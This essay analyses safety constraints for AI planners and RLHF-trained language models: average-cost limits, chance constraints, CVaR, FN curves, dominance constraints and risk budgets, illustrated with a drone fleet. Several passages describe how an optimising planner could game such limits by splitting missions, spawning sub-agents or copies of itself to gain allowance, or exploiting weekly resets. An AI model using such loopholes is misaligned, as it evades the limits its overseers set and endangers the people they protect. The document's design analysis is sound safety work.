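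An average below the limit doesn't guarantee that every answer is safe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts. One answer has a harm score of −10 and the other has a score of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model complies although half its answers are unsafe. It would still comply with *d* set at 2. A model can also lower its average by making safe answers more cautious without changing the harmful ones.

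To fix this, they replace each cost *C* with max(*C*, 0) before averaging. The two answers then have costs of 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 exceeds a limit of zero. The average can now be zero only if no answer is unsafe. During training, the method penalises only unsafe answers, with a penalty that rises to a set maximum, and gives safe answers no credit for being safer.

Peng and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama3.2-3B, a small model from Meta:

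| Training | Average cost (limit 0) | Safe outputs, by the cost model | Safe outputs, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Per-prompt penalty | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The model trained with Safe RLHF was well within its limit, yet nearly a quarter of its outputs were unsafe by the cost model's scores.

The researchers had used the cost model to supply the costs in training, so it is not an independent judge. It scored answers to test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, which also supplied the training prompts. The other judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, rated answers to 100 of those test prompts and to 418 others on physical safety, hate speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions. The researchers counted an answer as safe if it got more than 5 points from GPT-4o. GPT-4o was much stricter than the cost model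 but ranked the methods in the same order.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the offsets. The per-prompt penalty also produced a much lower average cost, so it may have pushed harder towards safety. The researchers also used a learning rate two and a half times as high for it. A training experiment on Alpaca-7B gives more direct evidence. The researchers chose a set of prompts on which the model's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. On these prompts, training with a limit on the average cost didn't improve safety further, while the per-prompt penalty reduced the number of unsafe answers.

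These results show that offsetting happens in practice, but they don't measure harm to people. A cost of −6.92 is a score without a unit, and one person may send a thousand prompts. A count of unsafe answers also doesn't record who receives them. If most unsafe answers go to people who ask about self-harm, harmless answers about cooking don't protect those people.

The models in these experiments are small and date from 2023 and 2024, but most later methods still constrain the average. Pandit and colleagues score each answer between 0 and 1, so no answer has a negative cost. They still constrain the expected score, so an answer below the limit can offset one above it. With a limit of 0.1, nine answers that score 0 and one that scores 0.9 average 0.09 and comply. The researchers say they chose the average because a constraint on every answer would make training depend on the single worst violation.

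Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model unchanged. In one version of their method, the model drafts several answers and a program picks the one with the highest reward − λ × cost, which they describe as a soft constraint on expected cost. They also report two alternatives to constraining the average cost. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs.

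### A penalty for unequal shares

Beckers and colleagues offer two ways to change the plain sum. One, the group penalty, adds α to the total when a listed group's average harm is at least β above the population average. They have in mind groups such as the people a government orders to work through a pandemic, or the residents of a neighbourhood where it builds a motorway.

Suppose the watchman is on the list as a group of one, and β is 0.005. Under plan B his expected harm is 0.01 and the average over a million residents is 0.00000001, so the penalty applies and the plan scores 0.01 + α. Plan A gives everyone the same risk of one in a million, so it has no penalty and scores 1.

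If the planner minimises this score, it prefers plan A whenever α is above 0.99, accepting a hundred times as many expected casualties to avoid singling out the watchman. If the designer instead caps the score at 0.01, any positive α rules out plan B. Plan A still fails because its total is too high, and plan D passes. The penalty therefore works better inside a cap than as a way to rank plans.

The list of groups has to be detailed enough to isolate a person at high risk. If it contained only groups of five, the watchman and four people at no risk would have an average risk of 0.002, and the penalty would not apply. The planner can also avoid the penalty by dividing the risk among three watchmen. Each then bears a risk of about 0.0033, more than 3,000 times the per-person cap. If the designer lowers β to one in a million to prevent this, the rule is almost a per-person cap, except that each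 person's limit rises with everyone else's risk.

The penalty is also the same size however unequal the shares are. Beckers and colleagues note that if every policy harms some listed group disproportionately, the rule again compares policies by the plain sum. An agent that cannot avoid the penalty then has no reason to limit the watchman's risk.

### Weighting the probabilities

Their other change is to weight probabilities before adding them up, an idea they take from *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*. That paper replaces *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ with *w*(*p*₁) + … + *w*(*p*ₙ), where the function *w* describes how likely a risk *feels*. In many experiments people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula with this shape comes from the economist Drazen Prelec. One version of it is

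*w*(*p*) = exp(−√(−ln *p*)).

It turns a risk of one in a million into 0.0243 and a risk of 1% into 0.117. Beckers and colleagues point out that people sometimes do the reverse and treat small risks as zero, as most drivers do with a fatal crash. The plans score very differently under the two kinds of weighting:

| Measure of total harm | Plan A | Plan B | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
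| Sum plus group penalty | 1 | 0.01 + α | 0.01 |
| Small risks exaggerated (Prelec) | about 24,300 | 0.117 | about 243 |
| Risks of one in a million ignored | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

Exaggerating small risks favors plans that concentrate risk on fewer people. Plans B and D have the same expected total, but plan D scores about 2,000 times worse because it spreads the risk over 10,000 people and each person's small risk is exaggerated. The paper proves more generally that in the plan with the smallest weighted total, at most one person has a risk above zero but below a threshold, about 0.37 for this formula. When the expected total is only 0.01, nobody's risk can reach the threshold, so the best plan puts all the risk on one person, as plan B does.

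The weighting discourages concentration only when a risk is close to certain. If a planner has to allocate one unit of harm among 100 people, a single certain victim scores 1, a coin toss between two people scores 0.87, a draw among three scores 1.05, and a lottery among all 100 scores 11.7. The coin toss has the lowest score of any allocation, so it is the best. A planner with *c* = 1 would therefore give the watchman and one other person a 50% risk of death each rather than let the watchman die for certain.

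The paper offers the weighting as an explanation of choices that governments have made, such as the change in the American military draft, but doesn't recommend such policies. Before the reform, men were eligible from 18 to 26, and the Selective Service System, which runs the draft, complained that they lived with the uncertainty throughout their early twenties. Concentrating the risk on 20-year-olds relieved everyone else of some of that worry. Worry is a real harm, but a cap on casualties isn't meant to reduce it.

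Ignoring small risks has the opposite effect. It rules out plan B if the cap is slightly below 0.01, but gives plan A a score of zero even though plan A injures one person a year on average. The score also depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities, because Beckers and colleagues apply the weight to each possible course of events rather than to a person's total risk. If the watchman's 1% consists of 10,000 possible accidents with a probability of one in a million each, each counts as zero, and so does his total. The cap on expected casualties was easy to enforce because expected casualties could simply be added up over steps, which no longer works with any weighting of this kind.

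Weighting helps with Norcross's circular ranking, in which the gas seems worse than one death, the death worse than five million headaches, and the headaches worse than five million drives to the pharmacy. A plain sum cannot reproduce this ranking. Let a death count as 1 and a headache as *h*. The death is worse than the headaches only if *h* is below 0.0000002, but the headaches are worse than the drives, which cause five expected deaths, only if *h* is above 0.000001.

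Weighting familiar and frightening risks differently, as Beckers and colleagues propose, can produce this ranking. Suppose *h* is 0.0000001, people treat the risk of driving as zero, and they exaggerate the risk from the gas according to Prelec's formula. The gas then scores about 121,500, the death 1, the headaches 0.5 and the drives 0, so the circle disappears.

This doesn't account for Norcross's further claim that *no* number of headaches is worse than a death. At the same value of *h*, more than ten million headaches outweigh one death. Beckers and colleagues suggest treating the person who dies as a group that bears a disproportionate share of the harm, which adds α to the weight of her death. But with α = 10, somewhat more than 110 million headaches still outweigh it.

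Their answer also explains how people react to risks, but it doesn't show that a safety rule should treat risks the same way. They cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's observation that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, presumably because they overestimated the chance of another attack. Deaths increased significantly as a result. An agent that weighted the two risks as the public did would have recommended driving.

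## Chance constraints and limits on the worst outcomes

A chance constraint leaves the average alone and limits how often the fleet may have a bad year. The designer has to define a bad year and choose the permitted probability δ. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write the general form as

*P*(total cost > η) ≤ δ,

where η is the largest total cost that the designer will accept. If the cost is the number of people injured and η is zero, this is the any-harm bound. If η is ten, a year with ten casualties still counts as a good year, so a planner that injures exactly ten people every year complies.

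Designers can also limit single steps, or demand certainty instead of a high probability. The survey by Wachi and colleagues covers most of these variants. For the drones they could look like this:

| What the rule limits | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of a high total | *P*(total cost > η) ≤ δ | At most a 1% chance of more than ten casualties in a year |
| The chance of ever entering an unsafe state | *P*(unsafe at any step) ≤ δ | At most a 1% chance in a year that a drone strays into the airport's airspace |
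| The average cost of each step | *E*[cost of step *t*] ≤ ξₜ for every *t* | At most 10⁻⁶ expected casualties on any flight |
| The total, with certainty | *P*(total cost ≤ ξ) = 1 | No drone ever uses more energy than its battery holds |
| Each step, with certainty | *P*(cost of step *t* ≤ ξₜ) = 1 for every *t* | No drone ever exceeds the local speed limit |

A limit on each step is easier to apply, because the planner can check its next action without predicting the rest of the year. But small risks add up, as they do under any threshold for single acts. To keep the annual chance of hurting anyone below 1%, the designer would have to set the limit per flight at about 2 × 10⁻⁸, a fiftieth of the risk that each flight carries.

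Wachi and colleagues show how to turn a limit on a total into a limit on each step by keeping a running balance. The planner starts with the whole allowance, subtracts what each step uses, and may never take a step that uses more than what is left. Since no step uses a negative amount, the total stays within the allowance exactly when every step stays within the remaining balance. For example, if a drone's battery holds 500 watt-hours and the drone has used 450, the next leg may use at most 50.

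### Limits that must hold with certainty

The battery example also shows how a limit that must hold with probability 1 can become impossible to meet. If the wind turns, every route to a charging station may need more than the remaining 50 watt-hours, which leaves the planner with no action that complies.

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, say the biggest difficulty with such limits is that the agent may have no action that meets them. In their example, the limit on harm for the next step is 0.1 and every available action causes 0.5. To deal with this, they assume that the best policy always stays below the limit by some margin, and that the agent has an emergency stop that can return it to a safe starting state from anywhere. Their agent estimates the harm from each action, adds an allowance for uncertainty, and considers only actions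 whose total is within the limit. If it reaches a situation where no action qualifies, it uses the emergency stop and loses reward for having got there.

Because the agent learns the costs from experience, even this method guarantees safety only with high probability. The emergency stop is also a strong assumption, since a drone that has lost a motor sixty metres above a street can't freeze in place the way a factory robot arm can. The researchers list the stop as a major limitation and suggest that future agents could learn their own way back to the starting state.

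For injuries, the condition *P*(*N* = 0) = 1 is the old rule "never harm anyone", which keeps the fleet on the ground. Requiring certainty makes sense for quantities that the planner controls almost completely, such as speed and altitude. Even then, according to the survey, policies that satisfy a limit with probability 1 usually earn less reward than policies that satisfy it on average.

### One limit for the whole city, or one for each resident

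A designer can write a **joint** constraint, under which the probability that the fleet hurts *anyone* is at most δ, or **separate** constraints, under which the probability that it hurts person *i* is at most δᵢ. The joint constraint is the any-harm bound. Separate constraints with the same limit for everyone are a per-person cap.

Using the same number in both gives very different rules. If each of a million residents has a separate limit of 1%, the fleet may injure 10,000 people in an average year. To make the separate limits guarantee the joint one, the designer has to split the joint budget so that

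δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ = δ.

The chance that the fleet hurts anybody is then at most δ by the union bound, whether or not the accidents are independent. If δ = 0.01 is split equally among the residents, each resident's limit is 10⁻⁸, the same as under the population-scaled cap.

If the accidents are independent, this split is only slightly stricter than necessary. The largest equal risk that keeps the joint probability at 1% is about 1.005 × 10⁻⁸ per resident, half a percent above the split's limit of 10⁻⁸. But if every injury comes from one shared fault, each resident's risk equals the probability of that fault. The split then limits the fault's probability to 10⁻⁸, while the joint constraint alone would allow 0.01, a million times more.

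Plan C, in which one fault of probability 10⁻⁶ kills the entire city, easily satisfies the joint constraint. But it exposes each resident to a 10⁻⁶ risk of death, a hundred times her share of the budget, so splitting the budget blocks it.

Equal shares also block plan D, as the population-scaled cap did. A designer who wants to permit plan D could let the planner divide the risk budget, but the planner could then assign the whole 1% to the watchman, which is plan B. A designer who lets the planner decide who bears the risk therefore needs a separate cap on any one person's share.

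### Turning a probability into a cost

In practice, researchers often replace a joint constraint with a limit on an expected total. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train a humanoid robot and a small drone. The probability that the robot ever left a set of safe states during an episode had to stay below δ. The direct approach scores a whole episode by whether the robot left the safe set. Training with this score tended to stall, perhaps because it gives the learner little information.

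They gave each step its own cost instead. In an episode of *m* steps, a safe step costs −δ/*m* and an unsafe step costs 1 − δ/*m*. Adding these up gives

total cost = (number of unsafe steps) − δ.

If the average total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, so the chance constraint holds by the union bound.

Satisfying the chance constraint doesn't guarantee satisfying the limit on the total, so the limit on the total is the stricter of the two. Suppose a drone has a 0.5% chance of straying over a school, and stays there for ten steps whenever it does. With δ = 0.01, it satisfies the chance constraint, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.005 × 10 = 0.05, five times the limit on the total.

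It is stricter only if late steps count as much as early ones. Mestres and colleagues found that training worked better with a discount on later costs, and they calculated how much this loosens the guarantee. Each of their drone's episodes has 1,000 steps, from 100 decisions a second for ten seconds. With a hypothetical discount of 1% per step, their formula multiplies the guaranteed limit by about 2,300.

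With δ = 0.01, the limit would be above 1, so it would guarantee nothing. Dividing the allowance per step by the same factor restores the guarantee but makes the constraint much stricter.

In simulation, the trained drone kept its rate of safety violations low and completed its task about as well as one trained by a standard method that penalizes collisions. The researchers say that their experiments did not meet some of the theory's assumptions and that the robots were safer in practice than the theory guaranteed.

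For the fleet, the same conversion replaces the event that the fleet hurts somebody with the number of people it hurts, so the bound on any harm becomes a casualty cap of δ. Researchers make the conversion for convenience, but it also closes a serious loophole.

### When further victims cost nothing

Under the any-harm bound, a year with one victim counts the same as a year with a million victims. Plan C complies, and it would still comply if its fault were 10,000 times more likely. The fault would then have a probability of 1% a year, and the plan would cause 10,000 expected deaths a year.

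The planner can use the same loophole while the drones are in the air. Suppose a failing drone is certain to hit someone, and the planner can steer it towards either a bench with one person on it or a playground with thirty children. The probability of harming somebody is 1 either way, so the bound gives no reason to prefer the bench. If the drone is easier to recover from the playground, the planner will steer it there.

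The loophole also grows after the year's first injury. If a drone injures someone in February, nothing the fleet does afterwards can make the year worse by this measure. The best policy by this measure is to fly carefully until the first injury and ignore safety for the rest of the year. Suppose careful flying has a 1% annual chance of an injury, and careless flying injures 100 people a year. The first injury, if there is one, comes halfway through the year on average, so this policy raises expected casualties from 0.01 to about 0.5, while the probability of at least one casualty stays at 1%.

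A designer can prevent the careless months by restarting the bound after every injury, so that the chance of a *further* casualty must again be below δ. Restarting doesn't protect the children in the playground or the city in plan C, because in each case a single accident hurts all the victims. Raising the threshold doesn't help either. If the rule limits the chance of more than ten casualties, it doesn't restrict harm to the first ten people or to anyone after the eleventh.

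Ignoring the number of victims protects against very improbable threats of enormous harm. The anonymous message about deadly radio signals had a probability of one in a billion, far below δ, so it cannot ground the fleet however many deaths it threatens. Remedies that count the victims weaken this protection.

### The average over the worst outcomes

A chance constraint limits a single point in the distribution of casualties. If the fleet may have more than η casualties in at most 1% of years, then its **value at risk** can be at most η. The value at risk here is the smallest number of casualties that the fleet exceeds in no more than 1% of years. The constraint doesn't limit how far casualties can exceed η in those years.

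**Conditional value at risk** averages over the bad years instead. To calculate it, we rank all possible years from worst to best, keep the worst share *s*, and take the average number of casualties in those years. For the five flight plans it gives:

| Plan | Average over the worst 1% | Average over the worst 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| A: a million people, independently, at 10⁻⁶ each | about 4.4 | about 9 |
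| B: the watchman, at 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| C: everyone, through one fault of probability 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| D: 10,000 people, independently, at 10⁻⁶ each | 1 | about 2.2 |
| E: everyone, through one fault of probability 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 10,000 |

Applied to the worst 1% of years, the measure ranks plan C far below plan A, which reverses the result of the any-harm bound. But it gives plans D and E the same value. Both plans hurt somebody in less than 1% of years, so the worst 1% contains all their casualties, and the average over those years is *E*[*N*] ÷ 0.01 = 1 for each.

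The average over the worst millionth of years does differ between the two plans. Under plan D, the probability that two or more people are hurt is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the probability that three or more are hurt is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the worst millionth consists mostly of years with two casualties. Under plan E, the fault occurs in a hundredth of the worst millionth and kills a million people, so the average is 10,000.

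A limit of 100 on this average would stop plans C and E but permit A and B, so the rule would still need its other caps. The limit would also permit a version of plan E whose fault had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, since 10⁻¹⁰ × 1,000,000 ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 100. The casualty cap permits a fault probability of 10⁻⁸, so the new limit is a hundred times stricter. But for any event rarer than the chosen share, the average still depends on probability multiplied by the number of victims. The anonymous message, with eight billion threatened deaths, would add 8 million to the average, so the limit would ground the fleet again.

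### A limit for every size of accident

Engineers who assess industrial sites often use a **frequency-number curve**, or FN curve. For each number *k*, it shows how likely an accident with at least *k* deaths is in a year. The site passes if its whole curve lies below a limit line, which TU Delft writes as

*P*(*N* ≥ *k*) ≤ *C*/*k*^α for every *k*.

The constant *C* sets the height of the line and α sets its steepness. With α = 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. With α = 2, they must be a hundred times rarer, which the textbook calls risk averse.

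Suppose *C* is 0.01 and casualties include serious injuries as well as deaths. Plan D passes with either value of α. Its probability of two or more casualties is 5 × 10⁻⁵, well below the limits of 0.005 (α = 1) and 0.0025 (α = 2). Plan E passes if α is 1, because the probability of its fault equals the limit for a million deaths, 0.01 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10⁻⁸. Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines* that when α is 1, a single possible accident has the same expected loss wherever it lies on the line. If α is 2, the limit for a million deaths falls to 10⁻¹⁴, and plan E's probability is a million times too high.

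TU Delft names industrial risks in the Netherlands as one application of such lines. In Dutch policy, the line is an orientation value for officials rather than a hard legal limit. A report for the Ministerie van VROM, then the Dutch environment ministry, cites two advisory councils that found the measure difficult for administrators to use and for many people to understand, partly because it is a graph rather than a single number and cannot be drawn as a contour on a map.

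A solver can handle a graph, but it will also use all the room under the line. TU Delft calls the line with α = 1 risk neutral, yet a plan can have accidents of many sizes. If a plan's curve follows the line all the way to a million casualties, its expected total is

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.144,

more than 14 times the casualty cap. With α = 2, the same sum is about 0.016.

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Two invented flight plans show how the inconsistency can arise when α is 1. One has a 1.5% chance a year of injuring one person, over the limit of 1%. The other has a 1.5-in-100,000 chance of injuring a thousand people, over the limit of one in 100,000. The line forbids both plans, but it allows the planner to toss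 a coin to choose between them, because that halves each probability. Any rule made of several separate limits has the same inconsistency.

Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise expected disutility, which means scoring each size of accident by how bad it is and averaging the scores. A coin toss between two plans scores halfway between them, so it can't make two unacceptable plans acceptable. If the score is *k*², plan D averages about 0.01 and plan E averages 10,000. A limit on the variance of casualties, which Wachi and colleagues mention for financial returns, would separate the plans by almost the same margin.

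Someone still has to choose the score, and a score that rises steeply enough to stop plan E also gives enormous weight to far-fetched threats. The line with α = 2 has the same drawback, because it requires the chance of killing a million people to be below 10⁻¹⁴ a year. The anonymous message alone has a probability of 10⁻⁹, far above that limit.

### Doing no worse than a reference

Instead of drawing a line, a designer can take the curve of an existing plan as the limit. The new plan must then satisfy

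*P*(*N* ≥ *k* under the new plan) ≤ *P*(*N* ≥ *k* under the reference plan) for every *k*.

This is a **dominance constraint**, which applies to harm the stochastic dominance relation that Tarsney used to compare acts. Plan E fails the constraint when plan D is the reference, because plan E's chance of at least four casualties is 10⁻⁸, while plan D's is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The constraint can also rule out a much safer plan. Suppose the only possible accident under a new plan injures two people and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening. The new plan's expected casualties are a fiftieth of plan D's, but it fails the constraint because it is twice as likely as plan D to injure two people together.

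*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models with a method called RAD. It aims to make the harm scores of a trained model's answers lower across the whole distribution than those of a reference model, which is the same model before safety training. Strict dominance leaves many pairs of models incomparable, so RAD uses a softer measure. It ranks each model's answers by harm, compares the two models at every rank, and adds up the gaps where the trained model is less harmful. The total must be at least κ.

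This measure ignores the ranks where the new model is worse, so a high total doesn't prove dominance, as Chittepu and colleagues point out. In the drone example, with plan D as the reference, grounding the fleet scores 0.01, the highest possible value. Plan E scores 0.00999997. Plan C scores about 0.009998, although its expected casualties are a hundred times those of plan D. Plans C and E avoid almost all the casualties that D causes in about 1% of years, but on average they cause at least as many in far rarer catastrophes, which the measure leaves out. The researchers say that in practice the ranks where the new model is worse typically almost disappear by the end of training.

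RAD can also weight the ranks. Equal weights correspond to the average, and putting all the weight on the most harmful answers corresponds to conditional value at risk. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with seven weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF, which limits average harm. Measured by the cost model that also guided the training, 93% of the Safe RLHF model's answers were safe. Five of the RAD versions scored 94% to 97%. The version with equal weights scored 92%, and the one that targeted a single rank, as value at risk does, scored 88% and varied widely between runs.

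The version based on conditional value at risk had the highest share of safe answers, and its worst answers were much less harmful. But its average harm score was higher than Safe RLHF's, and its helpfulness score from a reward model was lower. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated this version's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 29% of prompts and more harmful on 25%, with ties on the rest.

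## Adding up risk over acts, time and copies of the agent

The drones' limits so far cover the whole fleet for one year, and the numbers mean very little without that detail. Suppose the planner divides its work into missions of 10,000 flights, with a cap of 0.01 expected casualties per mission. At a risk of one in a million per flight, each mission meets the cap. But the fleet flies a hundred missions in two years, which together have one expected casualty.

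Every bound therefore needs an accounting window to fix which acts, times and copies it adds up. A rule that starts afresh in each window allows far more over a hundred of them:

| Bound | Limit in one window | Most it allows over 100 windows |
|---|---|---|
| Per-person cap | 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁴ for the same person |
| Cap on expected casualties | 0.01 | 1 |
| Any-harm bound | 0.01 | about 0.63 if the windows are independent, up to 1 if not |

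A planner that searches for the best plan will also look for the way of counting risk that favours it most. Under a per-mission cap, it can split a mission with 0.02 expected casualties in two. A daily cap of 0.01 would not constrain 500,000 flights a year, which average only about 0.0014 expected casualties a day. The planner can also hand half its flights to a sub-agent that has its own allowance, or start a second copy of itself. A software update also resets the total if the rule counts the new version as a new agent.

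### Two shots that pass and a pair that fails

Philosophers know this difficulty from *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006). In the paper's example, as Tarsney retells it, two skiers are coming down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless a marksman shoots that skier. Under his moral theory, the marksman must kill deliberate attackers to defend others, but must never kill someone who endangers others innocently. He can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing.

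Suppose the theory lets a marksman shoot when the chance of killing an innocent person is below 10%, and each of two skiers independently has a 9% chance of being innocent. Each shot on its own is within the limit, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so shooting both exceeds it. Under this theory, the marksman ought to shoot each skier but ought not to shoot both.

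This verdict violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". Under this principle, if it is appropriate to do one thing whether or not you do another, and appropriate to do the second whether or not you do the first, then it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases such as the one where a technician can defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires but sets it off if she cuts both. Flights over separate districts don't interact this way, so a threshold for each flight violates the principle.

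Tarsney replies that we should judge each choice separately and let the verdict on a pair follow from the verdicts on its parts. The marksman may then shoot both skiers. Smith and Jackson anticipate this reply by imagining a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet, which looks like a single act with a 17% risk. Tarsney answers that the marksman still makes two choices, even if he carries them out with one movement, because he controls each skier's fate separately.

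But if the marksman can only shoot both skiers or neither, Tarsney accepts that there is a single choice, which the threshold forbids. So the marksman may kill both with one bullet, but only if he could also have shot them one at a time. Tarsney calls this extremely counterintuitive and admits that he has no worked-out way to count choices. Each drone flight counts as its own choice, so his approach gives the weakest possible window for the drones.

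Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individuals, not groups, so the threshold applies to each skier separately. This is the reasoning behind a per-person cap, and it removes the conflict as long as the two acts endanger different people.

Huemer points out that the conflict returns when both acts endanger the same person. A woman who lives where two delivery routes cross may face a risk just under the cap from each, so a per-person cap also needs a window. He also describes a soldier who can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian or by letting a computer pick one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. With a limit of 10% per person, the rule forbids shooting the man but allows destroying the city. This is an extreme case of dilution,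 since a million people will die but each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

Lee-Stronach proves that any fixed limit that permits some risks and forbids others will sometimes give different verdicts on a series of acts and on the same acts taken one by one. A defender of such a limit could declare one level of description correct, such as the single act or the whole series, but would have to explain why that choice isn't ad hoc. This objection is serious for a moral theory but matters less for a safety rule, because the rule's author can stipulate the level, provided the agent has no say in it.

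### Judging the whole policy

The rule could limit the total risk of the agent's whole policy, meaning everything the planner will do. Splitting a mission into several smaller ones would then not allow the planner to take more risk.

Huemer objects that this forbids any large institution. He imagines courts that convict only when the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold. If the threshold is 10%, that is one in 10,000 per conviction. At that risk, the chance that the courts have punished at least one innocent person passes 10% at the 1,054th conviction, and after a million it is practically 100%. The courts would have to close or demand near certainty.

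His argument is strongest against a limit on the chance of *any* wrong, because that chance approaches certainty as a system grows. A cap on expected casualties also tightens with size, since a fleet with twice as many flights has to halve the risk of each. But that is the purpose of the cap for a city that wants few people hurt in total. Whoever writes the rule has to choose the number and the time period together. A cap of 0.01 a year and a cap of 1 a century allow the same average, but the second lets the planner use the whole century's allowance on the first day.

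Whoever writes the rule must also decide whose acts count. Huemer argues that if a jury had to include the risks taken by all other juries, the standard of proof would rise with every trial in the country. If each juror counts only her own past verdicts, two people on the same jury may need different standards. If all the drone companies in a city share one limit, one company can use it up and ground its competitors. Giving each company its own limit encourages operators to set up subsidiaries to get more allowance. A city could instead divide a fixed total among licensed operators, so that a new subsidiary's share would have to come out of its parent's.

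### A running budget

A designer can enforce a total while the fleet is flying by keeping a ledger of risk. It resembles the balance of watt-hours in a drone's battery, except that its entries are expected casualties, which nobody can read off a meter. Before each mission, the planner goes through these steps:

1. **Estimate** the mission's expected casualties, using everything known at that moment.
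2. **Refuse** the mission if the estimate is larger than what is left of the allowance, after subtracting past charges and current reservations.
3. Otherwise **reserve** the estimated amount, so that no other mission can use it.
4. **Act**, by flying the mission.
5. **Charge** the ledger for the flights that took off, and release the reservation for those that never did.

Suppose the fleet flies 50 weeks a year. An annual cap of 0.01 then gives a weekly allowance of 0.0002, or 200 millionths of an expected casualty. One invented week could go like this, with all amounts in millionths:

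| Day | Proposed mission | Estimate | Decision | Charge | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Parcels | 60 | Fly | 60 | 140 |
| Tuesday | Parcels | 75 | Fly, but wind keeps a third of the drones on the ground | 50 | 90 |
| Wednesday | Meals to a street festival | 100 | Refuse | 0 | 90 |
| Wednesday | The same meals to a car park nearby | 40 | Fly | 40 | 50 |
| Thursday | Parcels | 45 | Fly | 45 | 5 |
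| Friday | Blood to a hospital | 10 | Refuse | 0 | 5 |

If none of the estimates is too low, the week's expected casualties cannot exceed 200 millionths. This holds even though the planner decides on Thursday's flights after seeing how Monday's went, because expected values can still be summed when later decisions depend on earlier results.

The ledger has to count the risk of each flight against the allowance, whether or not anyone is hurt. If Monday's flights didn't count because nobody was hurt, the planner could take any risk until the first injury. Injuries themselves shouldn't count against the allowance, because one casualty equals 5,000 weekly allowances and a single accident would ground the fleet for about a century. An accident is instead a reason to check the risk estimates, which may have been too low all along.

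### Where the budget fails

By Friday, the parcel flights have used up the risk allowance, so the hospital doesn't get its blood. Missions draw on the allowance in the order they arrive, regardless of their value. A designer can reserve part of it for emergencies, say 30 millionths a week, but that part goes unused in a week without emergencies. She can also add a penalty for risk to the planner's objective, large enough to rule out low-value flights early in the week. Both methods depend on guessing early in the week which flights will be needed later.

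The refusal also illustrates a moral objection to such budgets. Tarsney finds it implausible that one person may take a risk that another may not, merely because the second has used up more of her lifetime "moral risk budget". Similarly, the blood is as valuable on Friday as it would have been on Monday, and the flight is as safe. But the objection is about what individual people may do, whereas the fleet's ledger exists to protect residents, whose total risk does depend on what the drones did earlier in the week. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep some of the budget in reserve for emergencies, but a weak reason to abandon the ledger.

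If several copies of the planner share the allowance, they can exceed it together even if each checks it first. On Thursday, with 50 millionths left, two copies might both check the ledger, find room for a mission of 45 millionths, and send out their drones, using 90 millionths in total. Programmers prevent such errors by making the check and the reservation a single step that no other copy can interrupt. A copy that loses its connection to the ledger has to refuse new missions. If a copy crashes after making a reservation, the ledger must hold the reservation until someone confirms that the drones never left.

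Dividing the allowance among the copies in advance avoids the race. Four copies could get 50 millionths each and never need to communicate. But one copy may then turn down urgent work while another has allowance to spare. The total also stays fixed only if a fifth copy takes its share from the first four. If each new copy gets another 50 millionths, the planner can raise its total limit by copying itself.

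Weekly resets also cause problems. Any allowance left on Sunday disappears at midnight, so a planner with parcels waiting will hurry to use it, perhaps in weather it would otherwise have avoided. It can also save all 200 millionths for late Sunday and use the next 200 early on Monday, taking two weeks' risk in a few hours without breaking the rule. A **rolling window** prevents this by limiting the total over *every* seven-day period. The planner can still use a week's allowance in one evening, but must then wait a week. Letting unused allowance carry over removes the Sunday rush, but lets the planner save up for a year and use the full 0.01 at once.

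Ignoring small entries causes the same trouble as treating small risks to a person as zero. If a designer shortens the ledger by leaving out any risk below two millionths, the planner can enter each flight separately, at one millionth, and none of the risk will be counted however many it flies. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) makes a similar objection to decision theories that ignore improbable states of the world, because an agent that follows one will act differently depending on how somebody describes the possibilities.

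### Falling satellites

Space regulators have faced the same problem. The US launch rules, in eCFR's *Safety criteria*, limit the expected casualties of each launch and each re-entry but set no annual total. The lack of a total matters little when launches are rare, but it matters more now that companies are launching constellations of thousands of satellites, which have to come down when they wear out.

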